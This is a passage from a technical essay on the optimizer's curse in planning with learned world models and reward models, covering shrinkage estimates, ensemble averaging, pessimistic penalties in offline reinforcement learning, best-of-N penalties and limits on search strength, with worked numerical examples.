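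In the example of the boxes of gold coins, the nine unreliable labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die has a variance of 66.5, which leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes. The factor b is therefore 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4. That is below the 50 coins in the correctly labelled box, so the chooser now correctly takes that box. The box labelled 60 holds 45 coins, so the estimate of 49.4 is still too high, mostly because the nine labels happened to be too high on average. With so few boxes, the estimate of τ² is also very rough.

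A hierarchical prior adds outside knowledge by treating M itself as uncertain. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical models, as did Rogard, Gelman and Lu in their paper on decision trees. The estimates then shrink towards a weighted average of a mean chosen in advance and the mean of the candidates' own estimates. If the uncertainty about M has standard deviation ω, the candidates' mean has a weight of

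ω²/(ω² + (σ² + τ²)/n)

When all three standard deviations are 10, the weight is 0.98 for 100 candidates but only 0.60 for three. A poor initial guess at M therefore matters little when there are many candidates.

Rogard, Gelman and Lu also tried the parametric bootstrap, which estimates the inflation by simulation. Its simplest version treats the predictions as the true values, adds new noise, picks the plan with the highest noisy score and records how far that score exceeds the plan's starting value. In the 100-plan example, this would subtract 14.5 points instead of the correct 17.7. The correction is too small because the predictions are more spread out than the true values, which makes the best plan easier to identify in the simulation than in reality.

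Empirical Bayes can badly overestimate the winner's return after a cross-entropy search, because the final candidates are not a fair sample of plans. In the earlier two-batch example, the second batch contained only close variations of one overrated plan. Shrinking towards that batch's mean lowers the winner's prediction from 140.5 to about 135.5, but the plan achieves only 117.7. Using the first batch's mean and spread, with the full noise of 10, gives 120.3, which is much closer.

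### What a wrong prior does

A wrong prior leaves the reported return wrong even when it does not affect the choice. In the 100-plan example, the winner achieves 117.7 whatever prior the decision maker assumes, but the reported return varies widely:

| Assumed prior | Reported return | Reported minus achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, τ = 5 | 107.1 | −10.6 |
| Mean 100, τ = 10 (correct) | 117.7 | 0 |
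| Mean 100, τ = 20 | 128.4 | +10.6 |
| Mean 120, τ = 10 | 127.7 | +10.0 |
| No shrinkage | 135.5 | +17.7 |

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people usually hold priors that are too wide, because a wide prior expresses ignorance. Shrinking the estimates with such a prior removes only part of the inflation. In this example, a prior twice as wide as it should be leaves three fifths of the inflation.

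The choice between plans A and B is less sensitive to these assumptions. Plan B stays ahead unless the assumed τ is above about 32 or the assumed mean is above about 119. A rough prior can therefore be good enough for choosing between the plans but too rough for budgeting from the resulting estimate.

Ben-Haim's own alternative requires a defensible minimum acceptable return instead of a prior. The decision maker picks the plan whose prediction could overstate the return by the largest multiple of its typical error without the return falling below that minimum. With a minimum of 110, the rule picks plan B, which tolerates an overstatement of 2.4 times its typical error, compared with 1.0 times for plan A. With a minimum of 120, it picks plan A, which tolerates 0.5 times, compared with 0.4 times for plan B. The rule does not estimate what the chosen plan will earn.

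### Evidence from randomised experiments

Technology companies face the same problem when they test changes to a product and launch those that seem to work. *SAGE* (2026), a study of automated improvements to the instructions given to a language model, promoted the best-scoring variant in each cycle, and the observed gains compounded to 29.4 per cent. The measurement noise was larger than the spread of the true effects, so the Gaussian formula shrank the gains substantially. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), published by Amazon, finds that raw estimates can significantly overstate a product group's impact, and that Bayesian estimates avoid this when the prior is correct.

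The prior is rarely exactly correct, and Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, designed a method for Meta that tolerates some error in it. They estimate the prior variance τ² from past experiments and set the prior mean to zero, because most changes have small effects. Ordinary shrinkage would use this variance for every experiment. The hybrid method replaces it with

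(d² + τ²)/4

where d is the distance of the experiment's estimate from the prior mean. An estimate far from the mean gets a wide prior and so little shrinkage, while one close to the mean gets more shrinkage than usual.

In simulations with a correct prior, ordinary shrinkage removed the bias completely, even among experiments selected for a significant result. Shrinkage became less accurate as the true average effect moved away from the assumed zero. When the true effects had very heavy tails, it was worse than no correction, because it shrank the few large, real effects too much. The hybrid estimates were better than the raw ones in all these misspecified cases, but worse than ordinary shrinkage when the prior was right or nearly right.

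Mudd and colleagues then compared the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The average absolute difference from the repeat result, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage (12 per cent lower) and 1.012 for the hybrid method (21 per cent lower). The repeat results are noisy too, so even perfect estimates would have differed from them somewhat.

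This is good evidence that shrinkage with an estimated prior works on real decisions, but it does not transfer directly to planners. Randomisation gives each experiment a trustworthy standard error, which a world model's prediction lacks. The hybrid method also relies on extreme estimates reflecting extreme true values. They don't in the 100-plan example, where the method would shrink 135.5 only to 127.4. If a planner's errors have heavy tails, as in the earlier example of freak overestimates, the method would leave those overestimates almost unchanged.

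Mudd and colleagues also describe a case in which shrinkage alone is not enough. If a company tests one change many times and keeps only the experiments that succeeded, the remaining estimates are a biased sample, so the analyst has to model the selection too. A planner would make the same mistake by scoring one plan with ten models and shrinking only the highest score.

### Averaging several models

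If K models have independent errors of equal size, the average of their predictions has a noise of σ/√K. In practice the models' errors are partly the same. If a fraction c of the error variance is common to all the models, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² · [c + (1 − c)/K]

The second term approaches zero as K grows, but the first does not. Error common to the models can still favour one plan over another, unlike error shared by all the plans. The table applies the formula to the 100-plan example.

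| Models | Error common to the models | Winner's predicted return | Winner's achieved return | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 135.5 | 117.7 | 17.7 |
| 3 | None | 129.0 | 121.7 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 80 per cent | 134.3 | 118.4 | 15.9 |
| Unlimited | 80 per cent | 133.6 | 118.7 | 15.0 |

Averaging the estimates of three independent models removes more than half of the disappointment and adds four points of real return. If the models share 80 per cent of their error variance, averaging three adds less than one point, and averaging any larger number adds little more.

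### The part of the error that changes the choice

Lu and colleagues studied which errors averaging has to remove. Their planners choose the plan whose predicted outcome has the smallest squared distance to the goal in the model's latent space. At each test state, they drew a fixed sample of 128 plans from the final candidates of a CEM search and executed each one in the simulator. Different models then scored the same plans, so differences in the result came only from how well each model chose.

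The experiments covered two families of visual world model: LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks and DINO-WM on two. Each released model was trained further in three ways, giving 18 configurations, each run with three random seeds. The extra training lowered prediction error in all 18, by up to 30 per cent, but its effect on the choice of plan varied. On PushT, a block-pushing task, one training method closed 57 per cent of the gap between DINO-WM's original choices and those it would have made with the true outcomes. On Cube, where a robot moves a cube to a goal, no method detectably improved the choices.

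Their explanation extends the point that shared error cannot change the choice. Multiplying all the predicted costs by the same positive number cannot change it either. Let ĉₖ be the predicted cost of candidate k and cₖ its cost calculated from the real outcome. The decision-relevant residual, D, is the largest error that remains after the best such adjustment:

D = the smallest possible value of maxₖ |a · ĉₖ + b − cₖ|, over all a > 0 and all b

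Here a and b are the scale and offset of the adjustment. The true cost of the chosen candidate is at most 2D above the lowest true cost in the set, because the chosen candidate still has the lowest predicted cost after the adjustment. Its true cost is at most D above that prediction, and the best candidate's true cost is at most D below its own adjusted prediction.

Suppose three candidates have true costs of 1, 2 and 3. Predictions of 12, 14 and 16 are far too high, but D is zero because halving them and subtracting 5 recovers the true costs. Predictions of 14, 12 and 16 have similar overall errors but make the planner choose the second candidate. D is then 0.75 even after the best adjustment, so the loss can be at most 1.5. The actual loss is 1, because the chosen candidate costs 2 and the best one costs 1.

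Lu and colleagues measured an averaged version of D, which equals √(1 − r²) when r, the correlation between predicted and true costs in a state, is positive. Across the 18 configurations, reductions in this residual during training predicted the improvement in choices better than reductions in squared prediction error did, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.61. One configuration on PushT and one on Cube both cut the squared error by 23 per cent. The residual fell by 19 per cent on PushT, where the configuration closed 57 per cent of the gap, but by only 3 per cent on Cube, where it closed 8 per cent. The 18 configurations come from just six combinations of model and task, so the difference between the two correlations is less certain than a sample of 18 suggests.

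An error that shifts all the predicted outcomes equally can still lead to the wrong choice, however. Suppose two plans end at positions 1 and −2 on a line and the goal is at 0. The first plan is better because it ends closer to the goal. If the model's predictions are both 2 units too high, they are 3 and 0, and the second plan appears perfect. The same shift in position makes the first plan look farther from the goal than it is and the second look closer.

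Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, used real outcomes to correct either the average predicted outcome of 300 candidates or the predicted differences between them. The error in the average was larger than the error in the differences in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting the differences still improved the ranking and the quality of the top candidates more than correcting the average did. Correcting the average was not detectably better on either measure in any of the 16 combinations. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the average worked better on two tasks, so which correction helps more depends on the setting.

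### Choosing by the consensus of three checkpoints

Lu and colleagues then averaged the costs predicted by three checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from separate training runs. They first standardised each checkpoint's costs by subtracting their mean over the candidates and dividing by their standard deviation, so that no checkpoint dominated the average because its costs were on a larger scale. The planner adds a penalty for disagreement between the checkpoints to each candidate's average cost, then picks the candidate with the lowest total.

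On the fixed sets of candidates, this consensus gave better choices than a single checkpoint in 12 of 18 configurations. The next table compares it with other ways of using three times the training computation. Gains are measured in percentage points of the gap between the original model's choices and choices made with the true outcomes.

| Method | Better than one checkpoint | Median gain | Planning computation |
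|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three checkpoints, chosen on separate states | 10 of 18 | +0.3 | 1× |
| One model trained three times longer | 6 of 18 | −3.1 | 1× |
| One model with the three checkpoints' average weights | 13 of 18 | +1.3 | 1× |
| Consensus with disagreement penalty | 12 of 18 | +1.6 | 3× |
| Consensus without penalty | 16 of 18 | +2.2 | 3× |

The typical gain is small. Averaging the weights achieved most of that gain without slowing the planner, but weight averaging works only for networks whose weights are compatible. With two checkpoints instead of three, the median gain was 1.6 points.

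Consensus can also guide the search. In each round of CEM, all three checkpoints score the 300 samples, and the planner selects the elites by the combined score. An overestimate by one checkpoint is then less likely to influence the next batch. On PushT with LeWorldModel, this raised the success rate to 92.0 per cent over 250 test scenes, compared with 89.6 per cent for single checkpoints. Giving a single checkpoint three times as many samples, which takes the same planning computation as using three checkpoints, did not help; the success rate was 89.3 per cent.

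The 95 per cent intervals for these two differences, 0.4 to 4.5 points and 0.1 to 5.3 points, only just exclude zero. PushT was also a favourable case. Consensus beat single checkpoints in six of the nine comparisons that Lu and colleagues had registered in advance, and the average improvement across all nine was 0.5 points. Success was already near its ceiling on most tasks, so there was little room to improve. Consensus also made planning considerably slower, with one planning call on Wall taking 74 seconds with three checkpoints and 24 seconds with one.

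Using several models does not guarantee good plans. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared an ensemble with another model on a simulated navigation task. The ensemble had a lower prediction error in the first training run (0.88 against 1.17), but its planner collided in 36 per cent of 50 episodes, compared with 16 per cent for the other model. The models had different designs, so this was not a direct test of averaging.

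### Errors that the checkpoints have in common

Lu and colleagues started all their checkpoints from the same released model, and those trained by the same method also shared their data and objective. To measure how much of the checkpoints' error was independent, they compared pairs of checkpoints on the 13 best candidates in each state. They defined the independent share as one minus the correlation between the two checkpoints' remaining errors, after standardising the costs. This share was between 0 and 28 per cent for checkpoints that differed only in their random seed.

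An independent share of 20 per cent matches the rows of the earlier table where checkpoints share 80 per cent of their error. Averaging three such checkpoints lowers the standard deviation of the error by only 7 per cent, and averaging any number of them lowers it by at most 11 per cent, which helps to explain why the gains were small. Configurations with a larger independent share tended to gain more from consensus (rank correlation 0.70).

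Combining checkpoints from the three different training methods increased both the independent share and the gain in all six combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Independent share, same method | Independent share, different methods | Gain, same method | Gain, different methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, PushT | 0.20 | 0.29 | +5.0 | +7.0 |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room | 0.10 | 0.16 | +3.2 | +6.0 |
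| LeWorldModel, Reacher | 0.13 | 0.16 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | 0.07 | 0.13 | +2.7 | +5.1 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 0.01 | 0.16 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | 0.09 | 0.32 | +7.5 | +14.7 |

None of the six improvements is statistically significant alone, but their agreement suggests that an ensemble should vary the training method as well as the seed. Training from separate starting points on separate data might further reduce the error the models share, but it would not remove systematic error or correct a fault in how the planner measures success. On Cube, Min and colleagues found that distance to the goal in latent space was a poor guide to the cube's real distance from its goal in all five model families, even when they calculated it from the real outcomes.

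Errors common to the models also make shrinkage too weak when the planner estimates σ from how much its models disagree. Suppose that 80 of the 100 units of error variance in the 100-plan example are common to the models. Their disagreement reflects only the other 20, so the planner attributes 180 of the 200 units of variance in one model's predictions to real differences between plans. It calculates b as 0.9 instead of 0.5 and shrinks the winner's prediction from 135.5 to 131.9, but the plan achieves only 117.7.

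Executing some randomly drawn candidates avoids this problem. The planner's operator can then fit a straight line that predicts achieved return from predicted return. The slope estimates b directly, whether or not the models share the same error, and the intercept corrects any constant overestimate of every plan. With 100 executed candidates, the slope in this example would have a standard error of about 0.05. The line is reliable only for plans similar to those executed, so it may still overstate the return of a plan found by a long search.

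## Penalising uncertain plans and limiting the search

Shrinkage requires an estimate of how much the plans really differ. A planner without one can use a pessimistic lower bound, which requires only the uncertainty of each prediction. The planner subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from each predicted return and picks the plan with the highest result. It can also search less, so that it has fewer chances to find an overrated plan, though either method can make it miss a good one.

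### What the lower bound guarantees

Let σᵢ be the uncertainty of the predicted return Vᵢ, for instance the standard deviation of its error. The rule is to choose the plan c with the highest value of

Vᵢ − kσᵢ

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that every prediction lies within kσᵢ of the plan's achieved return μᵢ. Then, for any other plan j,

μ_c ≥ V_c − kσ_c ≥ V_j − kσ_j ≥ μ_j − 2kσ_j

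The first inequality holds because the prediction for plan c is at most kσ_c too high. The second holds because plan c has the highest lower bound, and the third because the prediction for plan j is at most kσ_j too low. If j is the best plan, the planner loses at most 2kσ_j by choosing c instead.

This limit depends on the uncertainty of the best plan, not that of the chosen plan. Choosing by raw prediction has a weaker guarantee, because the same steps show only that the winner w satisfies μ_w ≥ μ_j − kσ_j − kσ_w, and the winner tends to be a plan with a large σ_w. In the earlier comparison of plan A (predicted return 130, noise 20) with plan B (122, noise 5), the penalised rule picks plan B for any k above 0.53.

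### What the guarantee costs

The proof assumes that the errors of all the plans are within their bounds at the same time, so k must grow with the number of plans. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses k = √(2 ln(n/δ)) for n options and a failure probability of δ. The formula holds for any errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

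For 100 plans and 95 per cent confidence, k is about 3.9. In the example where achieved returns average 100 and τ and σ are both 10, the winner's predicted return of 135.5 gives a lower bound of about 96.5. The plan achieves about 117.7, so the bound is 21 points too low and falls below the average return of a plan picked at random. If the errors are known to be exactly normal, a k of 3.3 is enough and the bound rises to 102.6. The guarantee on the choice is also loose, because it allows the chosen plan to be up to 78 points worse than the best one, while the average loss in this example is 7.3.

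A lower bound is useful to someone who needs a figure that the return will probably exceed, but it is a poor forecast. Subtracting 1.77σ would make the reported return correct on average here, but finding that number requires knowing how much the plans really differ, just as shrinkage does.

When all the uncertainties are equal, the penalty lowers every score by the same amount, so the choice stays the same. The penalty can improve the choice only when some predictions are noisier than others. In the earlier example, where half of the 100 plans had noise of 5 and half had noise of 20, the best-scoring noisy plan had an average prediction of 150.3 and the best-scoring precise plan had 125.1. With k = 1 these become 130.3 and 120.1, so the planner still usually picks the noisy plan. The precise plan scores higher, on average, only when k exceeds about 1.7. With k = 3.9 the planner nearly always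 picks a precise plan and gets a return of about 120, roughly what it would get by choosing the highest posterior mean.

A strong penalty can also make the choice worse. Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 101 with noise of 1, and another has 125 with noise of 10. With k = 3.9, their lower bounds are 97.1 and 86, so the planner chooses the first plan. If the true returns of plans average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the second plan has a posterior mean of 112.5 and about a 95 per cent chance of being better. The penalty therefore lowers the planner's expected return by about 11.5 points.

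### Pessimism in learning from recorded data

Pessimism is a common principle in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data and so cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pessimistic agent avoids regions that the data covers poorly, even when their true value is high.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, begin with a single decision. The data contain N(a) noisy rewards for each action a, so the error in the average reward has variance 1/N(a). An action that appears once in the data has ten times the standard error of one that appears 100 times, and it may have the highest average just because it was rarely tried. This is the optimizer's curse, which Jin and colleagues call "spurious correlation" because the chosen policy and the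 errors both depend on the same data.

Their algorithm for longer tasks works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates the value of every action from the data, subtracts a penalty Γ, limits the result to the range of possible returns, and takes the best action. Subtracting the penalty at every step prevents inflated values from passing to earlier states, as they do in Q-learning. The penalty is valid if, with high probability, it is at least as large as the error of the one-step estimate for every state and action. Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy's loss is then at most

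2 × the sum of Γ over the steps of the optimal policy, on average

This is the multi-step version of the 2kσ_j bound. If the optimal policy takes ten steps and the penalty at each is 0.1, the loss is at most 2. The theorem does not require the data to cover the whole environment, so this bound holds however little data there is on other actions. For environments where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues construct a valid penalty and prove that no method has a much better worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

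Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied the same idea to a learned world model. They replace the predicted reward r for taking action a in state s with

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u measures the model's uncertainty about what happens next. The agent then learns a policy inside the model using the penalised rewards.

The proof that this produces a lower bound starts from an exact formula for the error in the predicted return. At each step, the model may predict a next state with a higher or lower value than the real one. The predicted return minus the true return is γ times the discounted sum of these differences in value along the path the policy follows in the model. If u is always at least as large as the error in the predicted next state, and λ converts that error into value, the penalties add up to at least the total overestimate. The penalised return is therefore no higher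 than the true return for every policy.

The penalty needed for this can be very large. If rewards have a maximum size of 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and the proof sets λ to γ/(1 − γ). That is 99 when γ is 0.99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 cancels almost all of the maximum reward for a step. The proof also requires u to be at least as large as the model's error. In practice, MOPO uses a heuristic u based on the variance that the learned models predict, so its penalised return might not be a lower bound.

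Another method from the same year, MOReL, ends the simulated episode whenever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. MOPO's softer penalty allows a policy to take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a MOPO-style penalty with PPO, a widely used method for training policies, and applies the combination to real robots.

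### Where the uncertainty comes from

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the usual estimate of u is ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions from several models trained on the same data. Disagreement is meant to capture what the models have not learned, rather than randomness in the environment, which more data would not remove. Some Q-learning methods use a related form of pessimism, taking the lowest of several value functions.

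The models in an ensemble can also make the same wrong prediction. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call one cause "model inadequacy", meaning that even the best model of the chosen type is wrong. With enough data, every member of the ensemble can converge to that best model, which removes the disagreement but leaves the systematic error.

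Talvitie and colleagues demonstrate the harm with a simulated hallway in which an agent receives a penalty of 1 for most steps to the right. The agent wins a prize if it reaches the far end when a status light is at full brightness, and two prize lights then come on. The status light follows a fixed pattern that depends on earlier states, but the model's input is only the current state, so it cannot predict whether the agent will win. Its best prediction is that each prize light will be one third on, a state that never occurs in the real hallway. The planner treats a light that is one third on as off, so it never predicts the prize, and the agent never learns to walk to the end.

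One alternative they tested measures how much the predicted returns vary across outcomes sampled from a model. It worked with two prize lights but failed with ten. The model then gave all ten a one in 59,049 chance of coming on, so the samples almost never included the prize and the predicted returns hardly varied. Their method instead calculates the highest and lowest returns possible under the model, and relies less on predictions with a wide range. This range does not depend on the probability the model assigns to each outcome, and the method supported effective planning in their tests.

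### When pessimism pays

Xiao and colleagues compare three rules for choosing among options with different numbers of recorded trials. The pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty from each option's average, the greedy rule uses the average itself, and the optimistic rule adds a bonus. They prove that all three have the best possible worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor, so this guarantee is not a reason to prefer the pessimistic rule. They also prove that any rule that does well on one problem does far worse than necessary on another.

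The three rules suit different data. Pessimism works well if at least one good option has many trials. Optimism works well if there is a good option and every worse option has many trials, so that none of the worse options is overestimated. The greedy rule needs both the good option and all the worse ones to have many trials.

The condition for pessimism is usually easier to meet. Suppose a random subset of options has unlimited data and each of the others has a single trial. With ten options, the probability that pessimism has a smaller bound on its loss than optimism is at least 90 per cent. With two options, it may be only 50 per cent. This result compares upper bounds, not actual losses, but simulations with 100 options confirmed that pessimism does best on some data and optimism on other data.

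Pessimism therefore suits a planner that learns from recordings of competent behaviour, because the good plans are well recorded. If the recordings show only poor behaviour, pessimism keeps the planner close to it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates this problem with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. An ensemble's predictions differ about ten times as much for the second, so an agent with a large enough penalty always plays the first, even if the second would pay out every time.

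The paper's alternative is a policy with memory, trained to earn the highest average return across the models in the ensemble. It tries the second machine a few times and then keeps to whichever pays better. This policy earns slightly less than a pessimistic one if the second machine is worse, but much more if it is better. The comparison assumes that losses from experimenting after deployment are acceptable.

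NEUBAY, the full version of this method, uses 100 models and no penalty on uncertain rewards. It averaged 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method and 70.3 for MOPO. The best conservative methods also had higher averages on the other three sets of tasks. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, the best conservative method averaged 64.9 and NEUBAY 28.8. NEUBAY was the best method on 7 of the 33 datasets. It was among the best on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, but on only 3 of the 15 that recorded moderately good behaviour with little variety.

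The NEUBAY paper also adds a penalty to its own method, which is a more direct test. The table gives average scores. The penalty is λ times the ensemble disagreement, where the disagreement is first divided by its average over the recorded data. The last two rows exclude tasks that the method could not do at all.

| Tasks | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
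| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered every average score. The test favours the version without a penalty, because the designers had tuned the other settings for it. The effect of a penalty also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one recording of a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but strong penalties clearly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets.

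NEUBAY still guards against uncertain predictions by stopping a simulated rollout when the disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the recorded data. This cutoff limits how far the agent relies on the model, but it does not lower the predicted return of a plan that stays within it.

### A penalty for unusual answers

Best-of-N sampling allows a simpler test of pessimism, because the system only has to choose one of N finished answers. In the tests described earlier, a language model's accuracy fell when the system used reward-model scores to choose from more answers. Yu, Wu and Block tried to prevent this by subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers unlike those the model normally writes.

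They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K's training problems. The network's error is small for such answers and tends to be larger for unusual ones, so they use its square as the measure of uncertainty. Computing it takes about as long as scoring the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system chooses from 512 candidates.

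| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three sets of problems, although the network had trained only on GSM8K. The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary answer. This worked best on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, so using the reward model's scores made the results worse there. Much of the improvement may therefore come from preferring ordinary answers, and the penalty might help less with a better reward model.

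Accuracy also depended on the strength of the penalty. In a separate GSM8K test, with penalty weights from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 71.2 per cent without a penalty to 81.0 per cent at a weight of 0.8, and was 79.8 per cent when the system used the penalty alone. A penalty based on a network trained to reproduce random features helped much less, with accuracy reaching at most 74.9 per cent. For a simplified linear case, Yu, Wu and Block prove that the penalty's advantage over ordinary best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(ln N), under conditions they describe as somewhat strong. The squared error is not a proven bound on the reward model's mistakes, so the guarantee for lower bounds does not apply to the penalised score.

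They also criticise an earlier approach that keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to what the language model normally writes. They consider it too conservative because it penalises every unusual answer equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it.

### Shorter horizons and simpler policies

Limiting the search is a different kind of caution. The planner trusts its scores but considers fewer plans, or looks less far ahead. In 2015 Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis showed that an agent with an inaccurate model can earn more in the real environment if it plans with a discount factor γ′ lower than the true γ. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate their bound on the loss. With rewards between 0 and R, it is the sum of two terms:

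R · [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ′)]

2R/(1 − γ′)² · √(ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n))

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of samples for each state-action pair, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor γ′ for some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from neglecting the distant future, and the second is the loss from errors in the model. Lowering γ′ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from zero to 90R, but it cuts the factor 1/(1 − γ′)² from 10,000 to 100.

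Lowering γ′ also shrinks Π. With γ′ = 0, the agent maximises only its next reward, so the same policy is best whatever the transitions. As γ′ rises, Π can grow to include all Aˢ possible policies. Choosing from a smaller set reduces the effect of selection, just as the expected maximum m(n) is smaller for fewer plans.

The bound is too loose for choosing γ′. Arumugam and colleagues applied it to random environments with only ten states and two actions. The bound was lowest at γ′ = 0 with fewer than about 50,000 samples for each state and action, and at the true γ with more than about 900,000. In experiments in the same environments, with between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each, an intermediate γ′ had the lowest real loss, and the best γ′ rose with the amount of data.

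Arumugam and colleagues extend the argument to any restricted set of policies. The loss is at most the return given up by excluding the best policy, plus twice the largest error in the predicted value of any allowed policy. Adding policies to the set can only reduce the first part and can only increase the second. They tested two other restrictions:

- The agent plans as if a fraction ε of its actions will be random, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to the model's mistakes. An intermediate ε was best, and the best ε fell as the data increased.
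- The agent uses a smaller neural network for its policy. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, larger networks kept earning more in the learned model, up to 2,000 hidden units. Their real return started to fall after about 250.

Shortening the rollout is riskier than lowering the discount factor when a learned value estimates the return after the rollout ends. In the NEUBAY tests, stopping rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement, instead of the maximum, cut the average D4RL score from 80.1 to 22.5. The shorter rollouts relied more on learned values, which became severely inflated. In Talvitie and colleagues' hallway example, planning still failed when only one step came from the model, because that step could contain the decisive error.

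A planner can also score fewer candidates without shortening its horizon. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this to save computation in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*. They ran a small search and the full search on the same episodes and counted, for each search, the episodes in which only it succeeded. They accepted the first reduced budget for which any fall in the success rate was probably within a set tolerance.

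The budgets Li and colleagues accepted ranged from 3.3 to 80 per cent of the full search, and mostly gave similar success rates to it. When a LeWorldModel planner moved a cube, 13.3 per cent of the search succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the full search. For a planner called INTACT on an arm-reaching task, 3.3 per cent of the search raised the success rate from 85 to 100 per cent. INTACT starts from the proposals of a trained policy, so a long search can do more harm. But a smaller search lowered success in one case on Push-T, from 95 to 89 per cent. The right budget depends on both the model and the task, so Li and colleagues find it by running real episodes rather than by using the planner's scores.

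### Accepting a plan only if its lead is clear

Many agents have a trained policy that can act without any search. In *Second Thoughts*, Tran and Yu (2026) let a planner override such a policy only when the plan's predicted return exceeds the policy's by a margin that is large compared with the noise in the predictions. Their world model is stochastic, so simulating the same action sequence several times produces different returns.

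The planner first finds a plan with an MPPI search over 256 candidates. It then simulates the plan four more times and does the same for the sequence that the policy would follow. The agent takes the plan's first action only if

average return of the plan − average return of the policy's sequence > 2s

where s is the standard deviation of the return across the policy's four simulations. Otherwise the policy acts. The new simulations remove the luck of the random draws made during the search, which had helped the plan to win.

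Tran and Yu used this rule while the agent collected training data, then tested the trained policy without a planner. On three precise manipulation tasks, the policies succeeded 53 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent when the planner's actions were always accepted. Success rose from 29 to 75 per cent on assembly and from 14 to 35 per cent on disassembly, but fell from 53 to 49 per cent on inserting an object by hand.

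They also reset the simulator to saved states and ran different planning rules for 50 steps from each one. In the 1,054 states where the policy alone failed, the selective planner succeeded in 44 and the unrestricted planner in 25. In the 746 states where the policy alone succeeded, the selective planner failed in 13 and the unrestricted planner in 31.

The size of the lead was only a weak guide to individual decisions. When Tran and Yu carried out both options from the same state, the plan did better than the policy in 24 per cent of cases where its lead was smallest relative to s, and in 42 per cent of those where it was largest, so even a clear lead usually brought no improvement. All the repeated simulations come from one world model, so s measures the model's randomness but not its systematic errors, and a plan that the model always overrates passes the test every time.

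### Searching harder against a learned reward

*Goodhart in the Planner* directly measures how the strength of a search affects the real result. Its planner uses MPPI to search around the actions of a "cloned" policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. The planner scores 256 plans of 20 steps each with a reward model trained on comparisons, in which a person or a simulated judge picks the better of two recorded clips. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the planner favours high-scoring plans. Lowering it moves the planner from averaging many plans to following little more than the top scorer.

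Most of the runs simulated plans with the true dynamics, so the prediction errors came from the learned reward and not from a world model. The selection problem is the same in both cases, because the planner picks plans by an imperfect prediction of their return.

The central result limits how far selection can mislead such a planner. Let wᵢ be the weight of plan i divided by the weight it would have if all N plans counted equally. The distance moved is

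s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²)

It is zero if the planner ignores the scores, and √(N − 1) if it puts all its weight on one plan, or about 16 for 256 plans. Let σₑ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the plans. The predicted gain from selecting by score then differs from the true gain by at most

σₑ × s

The difference between the two gains is the average over plans of (wᵢ − 1) times the plan's error minus the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the two standard deviations, s and σₑ. Error shared by every plan does not affect the bound.

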